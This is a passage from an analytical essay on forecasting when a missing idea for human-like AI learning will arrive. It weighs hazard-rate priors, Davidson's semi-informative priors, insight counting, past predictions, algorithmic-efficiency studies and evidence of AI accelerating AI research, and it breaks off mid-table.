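The estimated chance of the idea arriving in a given year falls from 10% at the start to 6.7% after five years without it and 5% after ten. The median wait rises from 10 years at the start to 20 years after a decade of failure, so the median forecast date moves two years later for every year that passes. Uncertainty about the rate also widens the initial 10th–90th percentile range for the wait from 1–23 years to 1–90 years.

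How far to update depends on how good the evidence for the rate was. The forecaster in this example knows about as much as someone who has seen one comparable idea arrive in ten years. Someone who had seen four arrive in forty years would also start from 10%, but would lower it only to 8% after a decade without one.

A forecaster shouldn't keep repeating "5 to 20 years" indefinitely unless something, such as more researchers or better tools, is making success more likely. Hinton repeated it for two years, which isn't a serious fault, but repeating it for twelve years would be.

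### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to forecast AGI in this way. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how many researchers worked on AI, how much compute they used, and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

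The obvious tool is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events when all we know is how often they have happened. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years. But before any failures, it gives a chance of one half, so someone using it in 1956 would have thought AGI as likely as not within a year.

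Davidson replaces that one half with a lower "first-trial probability", which reflects how hard AGI should have seemed at the outset. If it's 1 in *X*, his preferred rate of updating gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within the first *X* years. After *n* failures, the chance in the next year works out at

1 ÷ (*X* + *n*).

This is the rule for a forecaster unsure of the hazard rate, with *X* in place of 10. Davidson's central choice for *X* is 300, so after 64 years of failure the yearly chance is 1 in 364, and the chance over the next 16 years is about 4%.

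In this calculation, the failures only lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far isn't strong evidence against getting it soon. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on *X*, which history constrains only loosely. Davidson considers how often people have succeeded at comparable things, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, or developments that transform work and society. He favours values between 100 and 1,000, and thinks values below 50 or above 3,000 are hard to justify. The chance by 2036 is 9% if *X* is 100 and about 1% if it is 1,000.

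Davidson also questions whether a calendar year is the right unit for a trial. If each equal percentage increase in researchers' total work counts as a trial, the central estimate doubles to 8%. If increases in the compute behind the largest systems count instead, it rises to 15%, because compute was growing so fast that the next decade would add a large number of trials relative to all those before it. He gives each of the three versions 30% weight and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

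A commenter on the forum post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the framework, calls the framework useless. The commenter doesn't think it makes sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to treat its probability as a guide to every later trial. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. He says nobody has to believe that AI research is literally a series of lottery draws, because the framework amounts to a family of distributions over the total effort AGI will take, flexible enough to express most reasonable views. His reply addresses the trials but not the difficulty of choosing *X*, which he says is highly subjective.

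He meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted using evidence about AI itself. That evidence can change the answer a lot. His 2021 estimate gave only a 20% chance by 2100, while his compute-based model of 2023 had a median of 2043. Most of the difference comes from the 2023 model's assumption that known methods will work with enough compute, which Sutskever doubts.

If Sutskever is right to doubt it, he can't use that evidence to justify an early date for a human-like learner. With calendar years as trials, the framework gives about a 5% chance of success from 2027 to 2045 if *X* is 300, and 10% if *X* is 100. To reach a high probability, Sutskever needs other evidence that the field is close. He might point to the amount of money and talent now devoted to finding the idea, or to his own unpublished results.

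### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, tried to forecast AI by counting insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that make systems more capable without using more resources. It assumed that AI progresses by accumulating these insights, and compiled a dated list of the major ones in the field's history. Users of its interactive model guess what percentage of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model estimates how long the rest will take.

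This has an advantage over Davidson's approach because it uses past arrivals of insights in AI instead of comparing AGI with other technologies. But the list shows only how quickly insights have arrived, and the forecast also depends on how many remain.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose insights have arrived at a constant rate over the 70 years since 1956 and will continue to do so. If researchers have found a fraction *f* of them, the remaining wait is

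70 × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* years.

| Guess at the share already found | Remaining wait |
|---|---|
| 20% | 280 years |
| 50% | 70 years |
| 78% | 20 years |
| 90% | 8 years |
| 93% | 5 years |

Sutskever's whole range corresponds to guesses between 78% and 93%, and few people could explain why they believed one of those numbers rather than the other.

The formula doesn't include the number of insights on the list, so a list of 40 and a list of 400 give the same date if both have a constant rate. Somebody could spend months improving the list and still get a forecast that depends almost entirely on the guess. A longer list can also make the forecast look more certain than it is. If researchers have found 40 insights and ten remain, the 10th-to-90th-percentile range is 11 to 25 years, but it is that narrow only because the calculation treats the ten as known.

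Someone who always guessed that researchers had found 80% of the insights would have expected the rest by 1981 if asked in 1976, by 2006 if asked in 1996, and by 2031 if asked in 2016. Two of those dates have passed. The guess might be right this time, but believing that the field is 80% of the way there hasn't been a reliable sign that it is.

Experts also disagree on the guess. Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs may be enough, which would put the share of insights already found well above 90% on a list of 40. Benson-Tilsen would put it far lower. He also asks people who expect AGI soon what justifies generalizing from tasks that AI has newly mastered to tasks that are truly novel. The same question applies to counting insights, since the missing ones may be harder to find than those on the list, or of a different kind.

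Someone whose predicted date for AGI keeps changing may still be right about how many insights are missing. A person who thought in 2010 that AGI was two insights away, and now thinks it is one away, may have been right both times if the transformer was one of the two, and wrong only to attach a date.

### How people have done at this

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the best-known study of past predictions, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts', and there was also little difference between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet arrived.

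People often cite this result to show that AI is always 20 years away. But a constant wait would be the correct forecast if the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year. Nobody knew what that chance was, so sixty years of failure should have lengthened the predictions unless research was speeding up enough to compensate. Research was speeding up, but few of the predictors tried to work out whether it was speeding up enough. Twenty years is also convenient for predictors, because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon.

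Some forecasters did lengthen their estimates. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. His expected wait had grown from 22 years to 41. In about 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates seem far more plausible now than they did then. But all three men extrapolated trends in compute, so if Kurzweil and Legg turn out to be right, their success will support that method rather than attempts to guess when new ideas will arrive.

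Surveys of many researchers are also unstable, though pooling answers might be expected to cancel out individual quirks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of wording at 10 to 15 years, nearly the full width of Sutskever's range.

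Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to check against, so nobody knows whether these researchers' 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time.

The spread of the survey answers is more sensible than the median's movements suggest. In 2023 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those dates were 4 and 24 years away, a ratio of 6. The ratio would be 6.6 if AI depended on one idea that had the same chance of arriving each year until it did, so researchers as a group were about as uncertain as they would have been in that case.

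#### Nuclear energy, chess and Go

A famous failure to foresee an idea concerns nuclear energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*, which annoyed him. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons.

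Rutherford's forecast was wrong even though he knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive. He was right that every known method used more energy than it released, but he treated the known methods as the only ones. Sutskever makes the opposite kind of claim, that an unknown method exists and will turn up soon, but Rutherford's mistake is still a reason to be wary of relying on a forecaster's eminence.

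Szilard's idea wasn't enough on its own, because he didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction, and he spent years considering the wrong ones. The right element turned out to be uranium, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split at the end of 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. So the project needed at least two ideas, five years apart, and then four years of building. Once physicists had both ideas, they could plan the remaining work, as MacIntyre's argument would suggest.

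H. G. Wells had forecast atomic energy better than Rutherford did. In Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933. Wells had no grounds for choosing that year, so MacIntyre would call it foretelling rather than prediction. But the novel shows that people can describe what a discovery will do decades before anyone knows how it will work.

Forecasts of when computers would master games have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that computers needed about ten more years to beat top players on even terms. AlphaGo did it in two.

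Errors of this size aren't equally strong evidence of bad forecasting. If the average wait is 10 years and the hazard rate is constant, there is an 18% chance that the idea arrives within two years, so Coulom may have made a good forecast and been unlucky. The chance of waiting 40 years or more is only 2%. The chess prediction was overconfident, and chess also turned out to depend heavily on faster computers.

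These stories are a biased sample, because people retell predictions that failed dramatically and forget the rest. A fair test needs problems chosen without regard to when anyone solved them.

#### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, collected mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and resolved them. The time to resolution was roughly exponential, with a half-life of about a century, so about half of the conjectures were still open after a hundred years, and about half of those were still open a century later.

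This supports the hazard-rate approach, because the waits followed a simple pattern even though each proof needed ideas that nobody had in advance. MacIntyre had argued that nobody could predict which conjectures mathematicians would prove within ten years, because the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can correctly sort every mathematical statement into those with proofs and those without. But a forecaster doesn't need such a procedure to say that a typical conjecture on the list has about a 7% chance of being settled in the next decade.

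A forecast based on this pattern is also imprecise. With a half-life of a century, the 10th to 90th percentile range for how long a new conjecture stays open runs from 15 years to more than 300. A century is probably too long for mathematical problems in general, since a conjecture that somebody proves in six months rarely becomes famous enough for an article. The rate can also change, and anyone who relied on it in 2025 would have been unprepared for 2026, when AI systems proved several results that had been open for decades.

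Sutskever's problem might be easier or harder to solve than a famous conjecture is to prove. Far more people are working on it, with far more money, and the brain shows that a solution exists, whereas a conjecture may be false. But mathematicians know exactly what they are trying to prove. If the missing idea had the same half-life as the conjectures, it would have a 13% chance of arriving within 20 years.

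### Are trends any more precise?

Many forecasts based on trends don't have much narrower ranges than forecasts made without one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from 5 to 44 months away, a ratio of about 9, while Lifland's ran from 10 months to 44 years, a ratio of 53. Sutskever's ratio of 4 is smaller than either, though he had no trend to rely on.

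The comparison is rough, because the milestones differ and the ratio between the two ends of a forecast grows quickly when the near end is only months away. It does not show that ideas are more predictable than trends. Lifland's range is wide partly because it allows for trends that stop short of the milestone. In that case, the date may depend on a new idea, and the far end of his forecast partly reflects how long that could take.

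If a trend does lead to the milestone, it gives a much more precise date than a hazard rate can. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold error in estimating how much a milestone needs changes the date by two years. The same error in a hazard rate changes an average wait of 10 years to 1,000 years, or to about five weeks.

Progress that depends on new ideas can be forecast, but by a different method and with less precision. Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can base the forecast on the content of the idea, but their arguments don't rule out giving probabilities for when it will arrive. For a single missing idea, the 90th-percentile estimate of the search time should be at least about 20 times the 10th-percentile estimate, and considerably more if the forecaster is guessing the rate of discovery. A narrower range needs a reason, such as several known gaps to fill or a long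 period of building after the discovery.

A forecast based on a trend is also easier to correct than a forecast of when an idea will arrive. By the end of 2031, somebody extending METR's time horizon trend will have five more years of measurements, and will probably know well before then if growth has slowed. Somebody waiting for Sutskever's idea may have learned only that it hasn't arrived. A good measure of how much experience AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar job would help. Steady improvement on it would suggest that many small ideas are closing the gap with human learning, and forecasters could then predict when a human-like learner will arrive by extending that trend.

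## What drives the supply of new ideas

AI companies hire more researchers and buy more compute every year, but using a constant hazard rate means assuming that the search for an idea will be no more intense in 2040 than in 2026. If more researchers and compute bring discoveries sooner, a forecaster could base the predicted date of an unknown idea on trends in compute, money or staff.

The gain in precision could be large. Suppose an idea would take 10 years to find on average at today's level of research effort, and the chance of finding it each year rises in proportion to effort. The table shows the 10th to 90th percentile range for the wait, and the same range if the idea is 100 times harder to find than assumed.

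| Growth in research effort | 10–90 range | If the idea is 100 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 to 23 years | 105 to 2,300 years |
| 10% a year | 1.0 to 12 years | 25 to 57 years |
| Doubles every year | 0.8 to 4.1 years | 6.2 to 10.6 years |
| Triples every year | 0.7 to 3.0 years | 4.3 to 7.1 years |

If research effort stays constant, misjudging the difficulty of finding an idea by a factor of 100 moves its predicted date by a century or more. If effort triples every year, the same mistake moves the date by only about four years, so the idea's arrival is almost as easy to predict as a milestone that depends on compute. Inputs to AI research have recently grown about that fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year and the total computing capacity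 of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. It is much less clear that the chance of finding a new idea grows in proportion to these inputs.

### How much compute an idea needs

Sutskever's examples of AlexNet and the transformer suggest that researchers already have enough compute to prove most ideas. He told Patel that the 64 GPUs (graphics processors) used in the largest transformer experiment would be equivalent to about two of today's. He also said that even the reasoning work behind OpenAI's o1 arguably wasn't the most compute-heavy research of its time.

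The transformer may have needed even less compute than he remembers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reports that the original paper describes a single machine with eight GPUs. Barnett estimates that all the paper's experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 running at full speed could do in about eleven hours.

Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine used almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Among the others, compute rose about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, about half of the 36 would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s.

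Training compute has grown faster than that, so a typical innovation seems to need a shrinking share of a large company's compute. But Barnett could count only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts, work inside closed companies and most of the later tests of whether an innovation still helped in much larger models.

Patel's objection concerns those later tests. He said that a laboratory with 50 ideas needs some way to tell which is the next transformer, and that companies like OpenAI were reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their compute among many projects, so SSI's disadvantage is smaller than it looks. His answer explains how SSI could have enough compute to test one idea properly, but not how it would choose which one.

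Suppose each of the 50 ideas takes two months to test. A company that can run one test at a time needs more than eight years to try them all, while a company that can run ten at once needs ten months. Ten times the compute brings the discovery forward by years if the right idea is on the list. Otherwise, the company with more compute only learns sooner that it needs other ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some evidence about what a small test can show. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers replaced in language modelling, at a range of small sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gives a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and roughly 350-fold at 2023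 levels.

A researcher with a few GPUs could therefore have seen that the transformer was better, as Sutskever's history suggests, but would have badly underestimated how much better it would become. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, and nobody would discover these with small experiments.

Small tests can also make bad ideas look good. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale (quoted in Anson Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, 2026). Ho adds that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Someone could have had either idea in 2019, but would have needed a larger model to find out that it worked.

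Researchers at the University of Chicago report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which seems to contradict Barnett's conclusion. Barnett gave every innovation equal weight and mostly considered only the first paper on each, while the Chicago team focused on the biggest advances and included validation. Both findings can be right if it takes little compute to think of a major idea but a lot to become confident in it.

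The idea Sutskever thinks is missing might take unusually little compute to confirm. If it lets a system learn from very little data, a small model could provide impressive evidence without an enormous training run, by learning an unfamiliar skill from as few examples as a person needs. Researchers would still need to show that the method worked for harder skills, but this result would be a better early sign than a small improvement in loss.

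### What the efficiency figures count

Forecasters often treat steady gains in algorithmic efficiency as evidence that research produces ideas at a steady rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the efficiency of language-model training doubled about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

To find out which ideas were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but the actual gain from combining them was only 7.9-fold because the savings partly overlapped.

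At the much larger compute levels of 2023, the researchers could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

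This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that many small changes produced most of the gains. It also means measured algorithmic progress can continue without anyone having a new idea. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, a company that used the same transformer design every year and only increased its compute would appear to improve its algorithms by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer.

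Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They estimated this by fitting a statistical model to published results from 230 language models, and warned that the figure might be too low if the transformer had helped researchers make good use of more compute.

The figure from Gundlach and colleagues has problems too. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extended the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction could make the total gain quite different, though the two big changes still accounted for most of it. Their experiments also didn't test the effect of better training data.

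Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test it. They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, while better designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. These models were also small. Patel and Han think newer designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Much of the data work was more careful filtering of web pages, which is not the kind of idea Sutskever is waiting for.

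None of these studies measures conceptual change very well. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes puts training on human feedback and long reasoning in a separate category because they changed what models could do, which "efficiency" doesn't describe well. Researchers have still tried to express the gain from reasoning as an equivalent amount of compute, and one estimate puts it at about ten times as much pre-training on some benchmarks. But a human-like learner would be valuable mainly for learning things that current systems can't learn from the same experience, so an efficiency trend is little help in predicting when one will arrive.

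### When ideas get harder to find

The equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used comes from a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. With *A* as the level of any technology and *R* as research effort of any kind, not only compute for experiments, the model is

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

The parameter *λ* determines how much extra effort helps, and *β* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, *λ* is below 1.

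Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, efficiency starts at 1, and each unit of effort adds 2 to efficiency every year. If effort triples each year, from 1 to 3 to 9, efficiency rises from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. If effort stays at 1, efficiency rises from 1 to 3, then 5, then 7. With constant effort, efficiency triples in the first year but grows by only 40% in the third.

Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

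AI research may be in a similar position. In a very rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies that 1% more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the return on effort is about twice as high. But Ho also thinks such calculations count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which would make the true return lower.

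The model doesn't specify what counts as effort. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs, so the company evidently considers experiments valuable. The estimate doesn't show whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, the two are good substitutes. In the version that accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading models, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. They couldn't tell from the data which version was right.

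*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields imply. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early to save compute, though they were discussing a future in which AI systems did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could do that cheaply, and even guesses would be useful.

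In the economists' model, rapid growth in effort may only keep ideas coming at a steady rate. If each major idea takes three times as much effort to find as the last, and effort triples between ideas, the ideas arrive at regular intervals. If effort stays constant, each idea takes three times as long to find as the last. The expected slowdown in compute growth around 2030 could therefore also delay a milestone that requires a new idea, if the search for that idea depends on large experiments.

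### Alexander's case against long delays

Data on major conceptual changes are scarce. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander lists six landmarks that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If such ideas arrive at random at a constant rate, six in about 70 years is consistent with an average of one every 5 years to one every 32.

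The rate may have risen, since four of the six ideas date from 2010 or later. If six ideas were scattered at random over 70 years, four or more would fall in the last 16 only about 3% of the time. But Alexander made the list by working backwards from current chatbots, so recent steps may look more important than they will in 2050. The list also omits backpropagation, which became widely known in the 1980s and made it practical to train networks with several layers.

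Even taken at face value, the list doesn't support a close link between new ideas and compute. Landmarks have arrived about seven times as often since 2010 as before, which is growth of about 6% a year between the midpoints of the two periods. Training compute grew at least fourfold a year from 2010, or more than 200 million-fold by 2024. A 6% growth rate puts major ideas nearer the top of the table of research effort than the bottom, where the date became easy to predict.

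Alexander argues that long timelines don't follow from the claim that AI needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine more, with a 25% chance of one within three years. He expects an idea as big as deep learning in sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

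These numbers come from a simple formula. If *T* years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is

*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, that is 75%. A forecaster who has to guess the hazard rate from a single past wait would use the same formula, so Alexander's method is reasonable for someone who knows very little else.

Alexander's argument is an effective reply to anyone who thinks a missing idea makes AGI too remote to worry about, because it shows that an early date is plausible. But his method gives almost as much support to a very late date. The same formula gives a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 1 to 81 years for another idea as big as the transformer, and about 2 to 144 years for another as big as deep learning. The chance of still waiting in 20 years is 31% for an idea as big as the transformer and 44% for one as big as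 deep learning.

Alexander acknowledges that the next idea may be harder to find, but he argues that growing fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI has been growing unusually fast, he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait for the next advance. The economists' model supports the claim that the time between advances stays roughly constant, as long as the growth continues. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* is more cautious, and thinks that rising compute and investment alone shouldn't put the chance of a new paradigm within ten years above about 25%. Alexander's formula gives 53% for an idea as big as the transformer.

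A bigger weakness is that Alexander estimates when the next major idea will arrive, which may not be the idea that AI needs. All six of his landmarks were important, but Sutskever thinks the resulting systems still generalise far worse than people. If a major idea arrives every nine years on average and each has a one in three chance of being the right one, the average wait for the right one is 27 years.

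Alexander also argues that companies will look for a new paradigm when they need one. He says leading companies won't risk pursuing anything else as long as larger models keep getting better. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, and then renewed progress. Their resources would help them test those proposals, and Patel's company with 50 ideas could get through its list in months. But Alexander's prediction assumes that someone has already proposed a good enough idea, and Sutskever complains that the field has more companies than ideas.

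Scaling may also never fail clearly enough to make companies change course. If Sutskever is right that current methods will keep improving without producing a human-like learner, Alexander's own reasoning implies that the largest companies will keep spending most of their money on those methods, leaving only a small part of the industry to look for the missing idea. That part could still grow quickly, as it did when Nvidia increased SSI's compute tenfold. But forecasters would need to know how much effort goes into that search, and the published figures for compute, staff and spending don't separate it from other work.

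## Whether AI can do without the missing idea, or find it

Sutskever's range could be too late even if he is right that an idea is missing. Current methods might produce AI that does research better than people while still learning much less efficiently than they do. AI systems might also find the missing idea themselves, or help people find it years sooner. There was little evidence for either possibility when Sutskever spoke to Patel in November 2025, but there was much more a year later.

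### Doing the work without learning like a person

An AI that learns slowly can still become very good at a job, because a company can pool the experience of many copies. Suppose a person needs one year of experience to become good at the job, and an AI needs 1,000 years (invented numbers). A company running 10,000 copies would collect 1,000 years of experience in about five weeks. It could then train one model on all of it and use that model everywhere. This works only if the company can record what each copy did and tell whether it went well, so slow learning matters most in jobs where experience is scarce or success takes years to judge.

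Much of AI research suits this approach, since companies keep records of their code and experiments and can score many tasks automatically. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) might therefore be compute-bound even if Sutskever's human-like learner is insight-bound. The approach may not work for research taste, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test of how much ordinary paid work AI can do. AI agents attempt projects that freelancers completed for real clients, and an agent's score is the share of its results that human judges consider at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the paper scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort when it announced the model in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's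 GPT-6 Astra.

The best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to about seven successes for every ten failures. If those odds rose by the same factor again over the following year, the score would reach about 95%. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining projects are presumably the hardest ones. Still, Sutskever was puzzled in 2025 that models scored so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy, and that gap is shrinking for this kind of work.

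Still, a freelance project has a written brief and ends when the work is delivered. The index doesn't measure whether an agent would do a client's tenth project better than the first, as a person usually would.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures AI on work closer to a SAR's. When OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

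AI can help researchers a great deal long before it can work alone. An agent that finishes half its tasks is very useful to a researcher who can do the other half. But if a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects any mistakes, an agent that succeeds at 46% of them completes the project 2% of the time, and one that succeeds at 79% completes it 31% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this calculation exaggerates the problem.

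If the odds of success keep rising as they did between March and October, agents will complete 90% of these tasks in early 2028. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The extrapolation is fragile because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may pick harder ones as agents improve. It also covers only tasks a person could finish in an afternoon.

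Some of the weaknesses Sutskever described have clearly become less serious:

| Weakness he described in November 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High test scores but little economic value | Much smaller on freelance projects, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% |
| Agents that fix one bug and bring back another | Probably smaller, since OpenAI's agents finish twice the share of short research tasks that they did in March |
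| Training exercises that resemble the tests | Unclear, because higher scores could come from better training exercises or from better generalisation |
| Needing far more experience than a person | Not measured by the Remote Labor Index or OpenAI's success rates |
| Not continuing to learn on the job | Not measured by them either |

His argument depends mostly on how much experience AI needs and whether it can keep learning, and these results don't settle either question. Companies can partly make up for the lack of continual learning. An agent can keep notes and read them before its next task, and a company can train each new model on records of what the last one did. Notes help with facts, such as where a client keeps its files, but probably less with skills. Retraining improves skills, but it takes weeks or months to do what a person does overnight.

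The most direct attempt to solve the problem reported in 2026 was SSI's rumoured model that updates its weights as it reads, which the company hadn't released by October. The BabyLM results show that ordinary engineering can reduce how much text a model needs, but not to as little as a person needs.

Slow learning would be harder to work around for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) than for a SAR. A TED-AI has to match the best people at virtually every cognitive task, including jobs that few people do and jobs whose results take years to appear. Pooling experience across copies works badly for those jobs, since 10,000 copies of an AI diplomat can't all negotiate the same treaty. So lacking the idea might delay TED-AI by years without delaying SAR at all, unless a SAR found the idea first.

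### How AI could speed up the search

AI could help people find the missing idea sooner even if it can't think of the idea itself. Suppose the search would take people ten years, with two and a half spent thinking of ideas and seven and a half spent coding and testing them. If AI makes the coding and testing ten times faster but doesn't speed up the thinking, the search takes three and a quarter years. Even if coding and testing were instant, it would still take two and a half. These numbers are invented, and the gain would be much smaller if most of the time were spent thinking of the right idea.

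If AI can also do the thinking, adding compute amounts to adding researchers. A company could then speed up the search for ideas by buying more compute, and the date of the missing idea would depend more on how quickly data centres grow.

Companies already use a lot of AI labour for research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures don't measure how many good ideas the agents had. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

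### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

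METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives several estimates, which vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
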